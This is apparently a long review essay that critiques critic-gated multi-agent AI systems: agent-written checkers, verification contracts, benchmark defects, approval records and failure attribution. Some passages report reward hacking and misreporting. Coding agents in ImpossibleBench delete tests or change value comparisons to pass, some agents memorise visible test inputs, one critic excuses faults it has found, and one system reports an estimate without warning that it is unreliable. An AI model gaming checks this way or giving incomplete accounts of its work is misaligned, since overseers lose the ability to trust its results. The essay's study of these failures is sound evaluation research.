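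The agents tested their checkers, but the tests shared the checkers' assumptions. For a repair to the Django web framework, an agent confirmed that its checker accepted a fix in one file but never tried a fix in the other files where the task allowed one. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty checkers closely. In eight cases, the agent had tested only solutions of the kind its checker allowed. In the other eight, the agent delivered its checker without ever seeing it accept a complete solution. The researchers chose these cases to explain known failures, so the even split is not an estimate of how common each fault is. More reasoning effort hardly changed GPT-6 Astra's overall score.

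A system could refuse to use any checker that has not accepted at least one correct solution. This would expose many checkers that reject everything, but it requires a correct solution, which may not exist before the producer starts.

### Tests written from a contract

Sion and April's verification contract adds a human step between the request and the tests. Their example starts from the requirement that users of a document service can read only their own documents. The contract breaks this into guarantees that a test could disprove, for example that the service rejects an expired login and never returns a deleted document. It then states the evidence each guarantee needs, such as tests that detect every fault deliberately introduced into the access-control code. It also records an open question for the human about whether an administrator may read everything.

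The experiment did not test the proposed contract. The verifiers received the written specifications directly and no human approved a list of guarantees, so the results concern tests derived from a specification. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the three services, each from a specification with ten requirements. The verifier that worked first from the specification and then from the code caught more planted faults than the producer's own tests did.

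Its advantage came from interactions that the producer had programmed correctly but never tested. For example, a payment service should recognise a user's repeated request even after the user logs in again. A planted fault that limited this recognition to a single login passed all the producer's tests.

Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the verifiers' tests were wrong, depending on the verifier. Most of the wrong tests demanded behaviour that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords made of characters that the system could not encode. Even a low error rate matters if a gate requires every test to pass, because one wrong test is enough to block a correct program. With 50 tests, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, such a gate would block about 40% of correct programs. After the researchers repaired their testing software, the strictest gate in the experiment still blocked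 some correct programs, mostly because of wrong tests.

### Turning a vague criterion into questions

Criteria written in ordinary language must be checked differently, because no program can run them. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, Pitis and colleagues split each rule into atomic questions, each testing one thing. Their checking model, VFM, answers each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". "Not applicable" can mean either that the rule does not apply or that the record cannot settle the question. The second case may need a human, so the researchers suggest checking a rule's preconditions as separate questions.

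*GIM* (2026), a test of reasoning across several fields, calls for criteria that are clear, atomic, measurable and independent of one another. To meet this standard for the invoices in the Team of Rivals case study, one might split "the reconciliation is accurate" into the five questions below.

| Question | Best checked by | Not applicable when |
|---|---|---|
| Does each of the nine invoices appear exactly once? | Program | Never |
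| Do the number, date and amount shown for each invoice agree with the PDF? | Critic with access to the PDFs | Never |
| Does each matched expense have the same amount as its invoice? | Program | No invoice has a match |
| If an invoice and its expense fall in different months, does the report note this? | Program | All matches fall in the same month |
| If an invoice has no match, does the report give a reason that the records support? | Critic with access to the records | Every invoice has a match |

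A critic can answer these questions from the records, and the producer can see from a "no" what to fix. But every question starts from an invoice, so all five would miss a payment in the expense summary that has no matching invoice. The company would need a sixth question that starts from the expenses, and it might not think of it until it found such a payment.

When a program can check a criterion, it should do so instead of a critic agent. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) compares a program with Gemini 3.7 Flash as checkers of argument graphs, which record how the claims in a text support or attack one another. Gemini found nearly all of the planted structural faults, but it flagged 11 of 112 correct graphs and sometimes changed its verdict when it was given the same graph again. The program made neither kind of error.

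Accuracy on the remaining questions is moderate. On invented conversations governed by rules from three regulations, VFM answered 88.8% of questions correctly after training on those rules. On rules from two standards absent from its training, accuracy fell to 77.7%. At the higher accuracy, if errors were independent, VFM would answer every question in a set of 20 about an output correctly 9% of the time.

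Violations were harder to catch in real records, and catching them is what matters most for a gate. On 50 real calls about insurance benefits, versions of the checker answered 83% to 87% of questions correctly, but they marked 19% to 26% of violations as satisfied, usually with high confidence. Pitis and colleagues conclude that such a checker suits monitoring and escalation better than enforcement on its own.

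Splitting rules into atomic questions can also worsen a judge's performance. On a set of dialogues with about 14 rules each, a larger judge, Gemma 4 26B, had an F1 score of 0.922 when it read the original rules and 0.807 when it read the atomic questions. Each extra question adds another chance of a false alarm, and a translated question may not mean exactly what the rule meant. The best score, 0.946, came from using VFM to pick out the three rules that the agent had most likely broken and then having Gemma judge those.

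Judging criteria separately also helps avoid what psychologists call the halo effect, which is the reason *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gives for doing so. A judge that reads the whole list at once may let its general impression of the work influence every answer.

### Tests written by people fail too

Before drawing tasks from existing benchmarks, Yin and colleagues audited the benchmarks' checking programs. They found defects that led them to discard 45 of 267 tasks (17%), including all 37 from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems. In 35 of the Terminal-Bench tasks, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Another checking program, meant to detect whether a web page triggered an alert, passed the page when the browser failed to start.

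Three tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks. Their checking program misread part of the test output and gave full marks when it found no test results, so a producer that changed nothing could pass. Five more tasks came from a collection on calling software tools, and their answer keys contradicted the public instructions about which details an agent could leave out.

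At least 39 of the 45 defects could let wrong work through, whereas the agents' checkers mostly rejected correct work. The comparison is loose, because a benchmark's developers usually confirm that the reference solution passes, which removes the most obvious over-strict tests, but no similar routine removes tests that are too lenient. Such an audit also finds only the defects that its own checks can expose.

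In Sion and April's pilot on short programming exercises, the only program that failed the hidden tests met the specification. It failed because the tests required a particular response to a negative number, which the exercise never mentioned.

### Meeting the letter of a criterion

A producer can satisfy a criterion without achieving its purpose, even when the test works as its author intended. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) gives an extreme case. Agents write test scenarios in plain language and then the code that carries out each step. If the code for every step is empty, the scenario runs without error and passes. The benchmark therefore also plants faults in the software and checks whether the agent's test fails when it should.

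The exact wording of a criterion can change which method looks better. *MAC-Bench* (2026) generates tasks for teams of agents, in which the parts of a task should depend on one another's results. The first criterion counted only the connections that a task declared. One method of generating tasks met it in 56 of 60 cases, and asking a language model directly met it in 55. A stricter criterion required every part to have a real link to another, such as a file passed between them. Only 4 of the first method's tasks met it, compared with 22 of the language model's.

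Both cases can occur without a producer that sets out to cheat, but some producers do look for shortcuts. Sion and April cite *ImpossibleBench*, whose tests contradict the written task, so any pass means the agent took a shortcut. Coding agents in that study deleted tests or changed how the programming language compares values. In another study Sion and April cite, some agents memorised the inputs of the visible tests and failed hidden ones.

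One way to keep a producer agent from writing code to fit a test is to declare the criterion but hide the test. Sion and April's producer knows the specification, but when a test fails it sees only the input, the result and the guarantee that the result violates. It may still write code to fit the failures it has seen, and hiding the test does not help if the criterion itself is wrong.

### Does the timing itself matter?

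None of these experiments separates the effect of declaring criteria early from the effect of having criteria at all. Sion and April come closest. A verifier that wrote its tests from the specification alone detected 90.6% of the planted faults, and one that could also read the code detected 93.7%. The second verifier also received altered versions of the program that its tests had missed and could add tests to catch them, so the result doesn't show that reading the code helps. But it also doesn't support the idea that tests written before seeing the code catch more faults.

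Writing tests without the code did expose more ambiguities. The researchers had deliberately left several points open in one specification. In four of five runs, the verifier that had not seen the code raised a question about one of them, how to treat upper and lower case outside the basic Latin alphabet. The verifier that read the code from the start never did, presumably because the code already contained an answer. For a system that shows users its criteria before work starts, such questions may be more useful than catching a few extra faults.

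In *TDD-Agent* (2026), an agent writes tests, then writes code to pass them. The full version lets the agent revise both the tests and the code, while another version keeps the tests fixed. On a set of code-completion tasks, the full version solved 78%, 91% and 59% with GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models, respectively. It beat every other version, including the one with fixed tests, by at least 6, 9 and 2 percentage points, in the same order.

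This result counts against freezing a producer's first guesses. It is weaker evidence against fixed acceptance criteria, because the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests, and no critic or user approved them. In most of the full version's remaining failures, the code passed the agent's own tests but failed the hidden ones. Revisable tests helped the agent write better code, but passing them was poor evidence that the code was right. No version wrote its tests after the code, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the timing matters.

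A direct test would have the same people write criteria before seeing any output for some requests and after seeing the output for others. The same critic would apply both sets, and independent graders would judge how well the approved outputs met the user's needs.

### What a fixed criterion locks in

A fixed criterion can catch any violation of a condition that its writer anticipated and stated precisely. Bąba and Chudziak's study shows what can happen when a condition is not stated precisely. Their format listed the permitted values for some fields of an argument graph, and the model that generated the graphs never departed from those lists. For the type of argument, the format gave only an informal instruction to use a standard classification, and the model used invalid types in 24 of 112 graphs. The program had no list to check these types against, and Bąba and Chudziak note that the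 language-model reviewer had no criterion to apply either. A declared list may therefore help partly by guiding the producer before any critic reviews the work.

Fixing a criterion also preserves its writer's mistakes, including omissions, misreadings of the request and needless restrictions. A system can limit this by holding criteria fixed within a job and letting the user revise them between jobs. Shankar and colleagues compare criteria drift to the way teachers update a marking scheme as they grade, then regrade earlier work. The equivalent in a critic-gated system would be to have the user approve each change and critics re-examine outputs that passed under the old wording.

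In the Team of Rivals system, a criterion that is too strict is much easier to notice than a missing one, because repeated rejections eventually send the job back to the user. A missing criterion leads to approvals, which trigger no review. To find it, someone has to read a sample of approved outputs and compare them with what the user needed.

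## Records of systems in use: what approval caught and what it missed

A critic-gated system logs all of its critics' rejections, so developers can easily count them. Counting mistaken approvals is harder because someone who knows the right answer has to examine the approved outputs. Published records of such systems therefore describe rejections in much more detail than mistaken approvals.

### 522 financial-analysis sessions

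Isotopes AI recorded 522 customer sessions with the Team of Rivals system. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues sort them into five groups.

| Outcome | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed at the first attempt | 130 | 24.9% |
| Resolved after the code critic objected | 337 | 64.6% |
| Resolved after the chart critic objected | 7 | 1.3% |
| Resolved after the output critic objected | 7 | 1.3% |
| Rejected by the user | 41 | 7.9% |

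The paper counts the first four groups, 92.1% of sessions, as successes. It compares the remaining 7.9% with a "baseline error rate" of 75% and claims an improvement of 67 percentage points.

The 75% is the share of sessions in which a critic intervened (392 of 522). It would be an error rate only if every objection were justified and every fault would otherwise have reached the user. Many faults would have been caught anyway. For example, the code critic caught syntax errors and misuse of programming interfaces, which often stop a program from running, so a single agent that ran its own code would notice them too. A fair baseline would come from showing users the first drafts and asking which they would reject.

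Some of the objections may also have been wrong. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues did not measure false rejections, and critics have several chances to make one in each session. If a session has eight steps, as the invoice job did, and the critic wrongly rejects 16% of correct steps, it would intervene in 75% of sessions even if the producers never made a mistake. The real critics did catch genuine faults, such as the missing invoice numbers, but the 75% intervention rate doesn't show how many of their objections were valid.

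The 7.9% counts what users disliked, so it isn't an error rate either. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues say the rejected sessions involved ambiguous requests, unusual accounting cases and matters of taste such as chart colours, but they don't say how many there were of each. The figure would include any correct report rejected for its colours and miss any wrong total that the customer never checked. If 5% of the 481 accepted results contained an error that nobody noticed, and all the rejected ones were wrong, the true error rate would be about 12%.

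All 41 user rejections came from the 392 sessions that needed more than one attempt. The other 130 sessions passed on the first attempt, and if users had rejected both kinds equally often, about ten of the rejections would have come from those 130. This fits the theory that approval after several failed attempts deserves less trust. But a user's rejection may have started another attempt, which would have moved the session into the group that needed more than one.

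It is also unclear whether the record covers every session. The system is supposed to escalate when critics keep rejecting the work, but none of the five groups is for sessions that ended without an approved result. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues mention 30 sessions in which the system asked the user for missing information, but they don't say how those sessions ended.

### Why the multiplied catch rates prove nothing

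By the paper's count, critics resolved 351 of the 392 sessions in which they intervened, or 89.5%. The abstract claims that critics intercepted over 90% of errors before users saw them, but the share exceeds 90% only if it includes the 130 sessions that critics approved immediately, in which they found no errors.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also model the critics as successive layers. They credit the inner loop, made up of the code and chart critics, with catching 344 of 392 faulty sessions (87.8%). The output critic then caught 7 of the remaining 48 (14.6%). They multiply the share of sessions that were faulty (75%) by the share that escaped each layer, get 7.8%, and report that this matches the 7.9% of sessions that users rejected. Their stated assumption is that escaping one layer does not affect the chance of escaping the next.

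The match does not test that assumption. Written as fractions, the calculation is

(392/522) × (48/392) × (41/48) = 41/522

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, so the product must equal the observed share even if the layers strongly depend on one another. The difference between 7.8% and 7.9% comes from rounding. The output critic's 14.6% is its catch rate on sessions that had escaped the inner loop. To test independence, the company would have to run the output critic on a sample of drafts that the code critic had rejected. If it caught far more than 14.6% of those, the layers would tend to miss the same errors.

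Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also write that the code critic was involved in 385 sessions, but they credit it with 337 catches. The difference, 48, is exactly the number of sessions that supposedly escaped the inner loop. The code critic seems to have objected to something in those sessions too, and the researchers seem to have counted a session as "caught" only if it caused no trouble later. If so, the inner loop's 87.8% catch rate partly reflects what the output critic and the users did afterwards, so it is not the share of errors that the inner critics detected.

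They conclude that 7.9% is a practical floor for automated review, since a fourth critic as good as the output critic would save only six more sessions. The arithmetic is right, but the output critic caught only 7 of 48 sessions, which is compatible with a true catch rate from about 7% to 27%. A critic with different evidence, such as the original invoices instead of summaries, could also do better.

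### What the retries cost

In the 392 sessions that needed more than one attempt, retries used 38.6% of the credits customers paid for and 21.8% of the processing time. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues call the credit share a 38.6% overhead. Overhead is usually measured against the cost of the first attempts, and on that basis retries added about 63%.

| Extra attempts | Sessions | Credits per session | Share of credits spent on retries |
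|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 157 | 22 | 19.6% |
| 3–5 | 126 | 46 | 31.8% |
| 6 or more | 109 | 102 | 48.1% |

Sessions with six or more extra attempts account for 68% of the credits spent on retries. These figures exclude the critics' first reviews, which count as part of the first attempt, so they understate the full cost of using critics.

The company could learn much more from the same logs by counting user rejections separately for each row. If users rejected 3% of the results that needed one or two extra attempts and 20% of those that needed six or more, it would make sense to hand difficult jobs to a person much earlier. That would reduce errors, and it would also save money because the longest sessions cost the most.

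### The invoice trials

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues compared designs by repeatedly running the invoice reconciliation, where the correct result was a $40 discrepancy between the invoices and the expense report. A single agent found this discrepancy in 6 of 10 trials, reported a wrong amount in 3 and found no discrepancy in 1. It expressed high confidence every time. The Team of Rivals system was correct in 18 of 20 trials.

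The difference between 60% and 90% is large, but the samples are small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.14, meaning that if the two designs were equally accurate, chance would produce a result at least this unlikely about 14% of the time. The trials are encouraging, but they don't establish that the multi-agent system is better, even on this one task. The paper's conclusion nevertheless compares the single agent's 60% with the results of the 522 sessions as if both came from "the same tasks".

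The trials also compare whole systems. The Team of Rivals design adds critics, a planner, specialised agents and separate code execution, and any of these might explain the gain. It took 4.2 minutes on average, compared with one to two minutes for the single agent. That is enough time to run the single agent twice and return a result only if both runs agree, though nobody tested this. At the rates in the ten trials, and assuming independent runs, this method would return a result 37% to 46% of the time, and 78% to 97% of those results would be correct, depending on how often both runs gave the same wrong amount.

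The two failures matter more to a user than the comparison does. If the critics approved those results, as the design requires before anything is returned, then one approved reconciliation in ten was wrong on a task that the developers had chosen and knew well. It is also unclear whether the session they describe in detail would have counted as correct, because their account mentions an unpaid invoice for $425 but no $40 discrepancy.

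They also tested whether a single agent could check itself. In five trials where the agent had found the correct answer, they asked it to verify its reconciliation. It kept the answer twice and changed it to a wrong one three times. They conclude that self-checking lowers accuracy, but they tried it only on correct answers, which checking cannot improve. If the agent starts out right 60% of the time and keeps only two in five of its correct answers, it would have to repair 90% of its wrong ones to stay at 60%. That seems unlikely, and experiments by Huang and colleagues with older models also suggest that self-checking does harm, but five trials that all started from correct answers are not enough to establish this.

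### An application builder and its critic

In March 2026, Anthropic published an account of a system that builds complete applications. Before each stage, the system's critic and producer negotiate a contract that sets criteria for the work, such as the 27 criteria for a level editor. The critic then opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and reports any breach of the contract.

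The engineer who built the system gave it and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its central feature didn't work. Characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls. The multi-agent system produced a game he could play, although a character sank into a platform it had landed on and a wall blocked the way through the level. The multi-agent system cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent.

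The critic was only one of the differences between the two runs. A planner had expanded the request into 16 features in ten stages, so the multi-agent system was trying to build a much larger program. With the multi-agent system's budget, the single agent could have made about twenty attempts, and someone could have kept the best. The comparison also includes only one run of each design, judged by the person who had built one of the designs.

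He reports that before tuning, the critic excused faults it had found, as described earlier, and tested only the obvious paths through the program. He read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, and it took several rounds before he found its grading reasonable. Even then it missed small layout problems, confusing interactions and bugs in features that took several steps to reach. The critic was therefore tuned to match one person's judgement, and he alone decided when the match was good enough.

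In a related experiment on web page design, the critic's scores generally rose from one version to the next, but the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of the run to the last one. Before the critic had given any feedback, the first drafts were already better than those of an agent without criteria, so some of the benefit of criteria came from telling the producer what to aim for.

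When the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 became available, he dropped the stages and had the critic review the work only after the producer had finished building. He found the critic an unnecessary expense for tasks the new model could handle alone, but it still helped with harder ones. In one run, which took about four hours and cost $124, the system built a music production program. The critic reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline, and in a second review it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. Claude cannot hear, so the critic could not tell whether the music sounded good.

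This agrees with the experiments on whole systems, where extra agents helped least when a single agent already did well. A company that adds a critic should therefore retest whether it still needs one each time it changes the producer's model.

Review of code written for real projects should provide a much larger record. Yan reports that, in regular use, Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes. That figure doesn't measure how many bugs the agent missed or how many of its reports were mistaken. To estimate those, a company would have to trace later failures back to changes the agent had approved and have programmers check a sample of its objections.

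### Simulations that finish and are wrong

Scientific simulations allow stricter checks of approved work. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* describes Paimon, a system that predicts the properties of materials by calculating how their atoms move. The paper distinguishes loud errors, which crash the simulation or give absurd results, from silent errors, which give plausible but physically wrong numbers. A critic most needs to catch the silent errors, because the user gets no other warning of them.

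Paimon's two critics review each subtask. They check simulation scripts before the scripts run, which saves expensive computing time. The critics vote, but a single "reject" sends the work back. The researchers first added an annotator, a model that marks the relevant passages in the software manual, and then the critics, measuring how many scripts were correct at each stage. In the last column, every agent runs on a stronger model.

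| Task | Neither | Annotator | Annotator and critics | Same, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal conductivity | 42% | 72% | 95% | not tested |
| Copper deposition | 0% | 19% | 34% | 64% |

The last two columns cover only scripts that the critics had approved, so those figures are the precision of approved scripts. For thermal conductivity, approval was good evidence that a script was correct. The producer often left out an option needed to calculate the flow of heat, and the critics noticed the omission by comparing the script with the manual. For copper deposition, two out of three approved scripts were wrong. The manual's explanation of where new atoms may be placed is split between two pages, and the agents tended to miss the restriction given on one of them. The critics judge from the record of the producer's work, so they probably didn't see the right page if the producer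 never opened it.

A model graded the scripts against a checklist. Three human evaluators judged 50 of them without seeing the checklist or its results, and agreed with the model in every case.

The researchers then tested the complete system on a longer task, calculating how fast lithium ions move through a liquid battery electrolyte. They replaced the slow simulations with precomputed results to make hundreds of runs practical. Of the final-stage runs, 17.8% gave a wrong answer within a factor of two of the right one without critics, compared with 7.5% with critics. These errors are the hardest for a user to spot. The rest of the system was unchanged, so this comparison isolates the critics' effect better than most.

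They also did 30 complete runs with the simulations included, and 30 more with a single agent that had the same knowledge and tools.

| Result delivered to the user | Paimon with critics | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, or only harmless deviations | 26 | 17 |
| Loud error | 0 | 1 |
| Silent error | 4 | 12 |

A difference this large in silent errors would be fairly unlikely by chance (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p about 0.04). However, the single agent used only 55% as many output tokens from the main model, and the researchers warn that they did not try to get the best possible performance from it. Four of the authors also contributed to the evaluations, so the grading was not clearly independent.

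The system still made silent errors in four of 30 runs (13%). In one of them, it reported an estimate without warning that the simulation had not run long enough to make it reliable. In three other runs, it reported a similar number but said that the estimate was inadequate, and the researchers counted those errors as harmless. The critics review the subtasks but not the final answer, which the coordinating agent writes, so the summary can mislead the user even when every step has passed.

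### Proofs that mathematicians judged afterwards

Research mathematics offers the best outside grading, because independent specialists can judge whether a system's proof is correct. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, sets problems from its members' own research whose proofs they have not published. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the organisers released the first ten problems as an informal experiment and did not grade them.

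Google DeepMind entered Aletheia in FirstProof, a set of ten mathematics problems. Aletheia is an agent that writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language, checks it and revises it. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the experts consulted judged six of its solutions correct. The experts disagreed on one of the six, and InfoQ (2026) puts the vote at five to two. For the other four problems, Aletheia either reported that it had found no solution or ran out of time. InfoQ quotes the developers as calling this self-filtering a key design principle.

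Counted by problem, precision was 100% and coverage was 60%, which is what a critic-gated system should aim for. But six answers are too few to establish that precision is high. A system whose answers were right only 61% of the time would get six out of six right about once in twenty attempts.

Counting by problem may also hide a mistaken approval. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) classes one Aletheia proof, 7B, as valid and another, 7A, as invalid because 7A contains a well-hidden error about multiplicity. The two are apparently alternative answers to the seventh problem. If Aletheia's own checker approved both, one of its approvals was wrong even though the problem counts as solved. A separate step-by-step checker built on GPT-5.4 rejected 7A in nine runs out of ten, but marked the faulty step as valid in the tenth. It also initially marked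 a correct step in 7B as flawed because the step differed from the published literature.

Aletheia's record on a larger and less selective set of problems is harder to interpret. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, it attempted 700 problems listed as open from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős and claimed to have solved 212. Mathematicians could judge the correctness of 200 of those claims. Four were new, autonomous solutions to open problems. Precision may be higher than four in 212, since a correct proof of a known result would not count as new. But the agent's approval only narrowed 700 problems to 212 claimed solutions, and anyone who wanted new results still needed specialists to read all 212 to find them.

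A system that withholds some answers can still be unreliable on the ones it submits. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports results for First Proof's third batch of ten problems, in which two or three referees graded each submission from −1 to 1 and a withheld answer scored zero. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems and got three of the other five right, a precision of 60%. ProofCouncil got nine right and GPT-6 Astra seven, so their precision was at least 90% and 70%, even if they answered all ten. With only ten problems, Siege's lower precision could be due to chance.

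In the second batch, more computation produced more correct proofs. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that referees accepted the system's answers to six of the nine problems analysed, with at most minor revisions. They rejected two, and technical failures prevented a submission for the ninth. A single query to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four. ProofCouncil cost about $350 per problem, compared with $12 for the single query. For a mathematician stuck on one important lemma, $350 is cheap, but a quarter of the submitted proofs were wrong, so an expert had to read every one.

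*QED* (2026) describes a system that uses separate agents to write and check proofs, in order to prevent circular reasoning. The system solved five research projects, and the experts who had proposed them accepted every proof that the checker had accepted. The paper calls this a false-positive rate of zero. Calculating that rate, α, requires knowing how many wrong proofs the checker reviewed, but the paper does not report its unsuccessful cases in full because people are still working on some of the problems. The result shows an observed precision of 100% on a handful of proofs, which is compatible with a true precision not far above one half.

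How experts grade matters too. In *RMA* (2026), at least three mathematicians independently judged the solutions to each problem, which they saw in random order without knowing which system had written them. The study counted the four problems that Aletheia left unanswered as failures only when comparing the number of problems solved. It left them out of the expert grading, which keeps wrong answers separate from withheld ones.

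Unless outside experts examine the results, a record can show that critics rejected some claims, but not that the claims they approved were correct. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) gave three arrangements of agents a problem in economic theory, which was to design payments that discourage grade inflation. In one arrangement, a model proposed results and a model from another company tried to refute them, and the pair caught three of its own false claims. In a larger team, a reviewer with the power to block results rejected a scheme for rewarding honest grading. The scheme could not reward honesty because it scored each teacher with a statistic that did not depend on what the teacher knew. But Koren states that the mathematics that passed review remains unverified, and none of the arrangements produced the mechanism he had asked for. The most polished document came from a single agent whose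 work nobody else had checked, so a reader could not have judged reliability by appearance.

The same problem now exists on a much larger scale. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) groups into 372 families of results from about 4,000 attempted problems. About half were unverified at release. The selection was strict, since OpenAI published nothing on most of the attempted problems. But strictness alone is little evidence of precision, because a process that discards nine answers out of ten can still keep the most convincing wrong ones.

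In August, OpenAI released results on ten open problems, all with certificates from the proof assistant Lean. Mathematicians reading these results need only confirm that the formal statements match the problems. If a manuscript has no certificate, they have to check the whole argument, and the number of people able to do that has not grown with the number of manuscripts.

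## Accountability: who can answer for an approved output

When an accountant finds an error in an approved reconciliation, the company needs to see how the system produced the result, find the step that went wrong, and know who has to correct it. People call all of these "accountability", but a system can provide one without the others. The company may have a complete log and still be unable to find where the mistake began, or it may find the mistake and still not know who has to pay for the damage.

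### What a gate adds to the record

A developer can log every tool call, program and result of a single agent, so Vijayaraghavan and colleagues are too harsh when they describe single agents as having "no decision trail". A critic-gated system can add a record of judgements.

| After an error, an investigator looks for | Single agent with full logging | Critic-gated system |
|---|---|---|
| How the system handled the data | Tool calls, code and results | The same, for every agent |
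| What counted as success | The user's request | The written criteria and who approved them |
| Who judged the work | The agent's own statement that it had finished | Each critic's verdict and stated reason |
| Why the work changed | Successive edits | Each rejected draft and the objection to it |
| What reached a person | Any questions the agent asked | Escalations, with the checks that failed |

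The Team of Rivals system logs each critic decision, retry and escalation separately. It also saves the full state of all its agents at every decision point, so a user can return to an earlier point and try something else. For each table column, it records the source columns and calculations that produced the values. A user can trace a result back to its sources, or trace a corrected fact forward to everything that relied on it. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues did not measure how often such tracing finds the cause of an error.

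The manufacturing system that Hoang and colleagues describe goes further by making the record a condition of approval. Its critic must accept a recommendation, send it back for revision or escalate it. To accept, the critic must trace every number to the output of a particular calculation tool and every machining rule to a passage in the system's knowledge base. It must also find the proposed correction physically plausible and within safety limits. If any of these checks fails, the critic cannot accept the recommendation, even if its overall quality score is high.

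If the critic reaches its revision limit, it must escalate to an engineer, who receives the recommendation, the failed checks and a list of the information that would settle the matter. An engineer can overrule the critic, but the system logs the decision and who accepted the risk.

A number can have a complete audit trail and still be wrong, for example because the system ran the wrong calculation. In one experiment, Hoang and colleagues hid some of the tools a task required and compared runs with and without the critic. The critic raised the average score for choosing the right tools from 0.29 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect, but the runs often still had missing or unnecessary calculations. The researchers did not test whether engineers could use the audit trail to find a mistake.

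### Tracing one wrong figure

Suppose the approved invoice report from the Team of Rivals case study lists a cloud bill at $1,240, but the PDF shows $1,364. An investigator can trace the figure through the combined invoice table to the step that extracted the cloud bills. The log for that step contains two drafts. The code critic rejected the first because it had no dollar totals, as happened in the real session. In this hypothetical, the producer then filled the totals column with the first amount on each page, which was the subtotal before tax.

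The criterion required every record to have a number, a date and an amount in dollars. The second draft met it, so the critic approved the draft. Later, the output critic saw a summary in which $1,240 looked normal, and approved the report.

The investigator could also have traced the error to the faulty extraction code from a single agent's log. The critic-gated system's log also shows that the output was checked at that point against a criterion that was too weak. The planner wrote the criterion and the user approved it, but neither required a comparison with the PDF. The company now knows to change the criterion as well as the code, because otherwise the next producer could make the same mistake and pass the check. The investigator needs the full log for this because the system does not send rejected drafts to the planner.

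### What the record leaves out

A critic's stated reason may not be what caused its verdict. The judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* mostly kept their verdicts when researchers reversed the criteria, so they could have cited a criterion without relying on it. An investigator who reads "rejected because the totals are missing" therefore has a plausible explanation but doesn't know whether the missing totals caused the rejection.

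With saved states, an investigator can test a critic's explanation for its verdict. After a rejection, the investigator can repair only the fault that the critic named and run the critic again. If it still rejects the work, the stated reason was at most part of the cause. After an approval, the investigator can insert a fault that the criteria forbid and see whether the verdict changes. Verdicts vary between runs, so the investigator needs to repeat each test several times.

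Such tests also require the same model, but a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, as Claude Opus 4.7's did in *HALLMARK*. A company that reruns a critic six months after an error may be testing a different critic from the one that approved the work.

### Finding the step that failed

Researchers call the search for the agent and step responsible for a failure "failure attribution". Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a test for it called Who&When in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, which were trying to answer questions that required web searches, files or calculations.

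The researchers looked for the decisive error in each log. A mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps to follow from that action, would turn the failed run into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the cause.

Applying this definition is hard even for people. Three experts spent 84 hours on the logs, or about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers. They settled these cases by discussion, so some of the "correct" answers are negotiated judgements.

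GPT-4o did much worse. When it read a whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases on average. It found the right step more often when it read the log one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of cases. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, it almost never found the right step.

Newer models and methods have improved on this considerably. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which steps used information from which earlier ones, mark suspicious steps, and trace how each suspected error spread. The model then picks the decisive error from the suspicious steps. The table compares this method with reading the whole log, using GLM-5.2 for both.

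| Failed runs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural failures (Who&When) | Read the whole log | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Natural failures (Who&When) | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Planted errors (Who&When Pro) | Read the whole log | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Planted errors (Who&When Pro) | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Who&When Pro is a larger collection of 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that its developers inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the cases where the result became wrong. The cause of each failure is therefore certain, but it also seems easier to find. The simple method located the right step four times as often on these runs as on natural failures. A single mistake stands out in an otherwise sound run, whereas a natural failure may contain several. The figures for natural failures are therefore a better guide to real disputes, and on those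 failures the best method still picks the wrong step almost half the time.

An agent can also repeat an error that it did not make. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly found that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents passed on the error. The paper's method checks whether the receiving agent introduced, inherited or repaired an error at selected handovers between steps.

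Guo and colleagues compared eight methods on 1,228 failed runs without giving the methods the correct answers. Their own method did best on average, finding the agent at fault in 66.8% of cases and the faulty step in 57.6%. But most of the runs contained planted errors. On natural failures of a hand-built system, their method found the faulty step in 31.0% of cases, no more often than a simple method that repeatedly halves the log.

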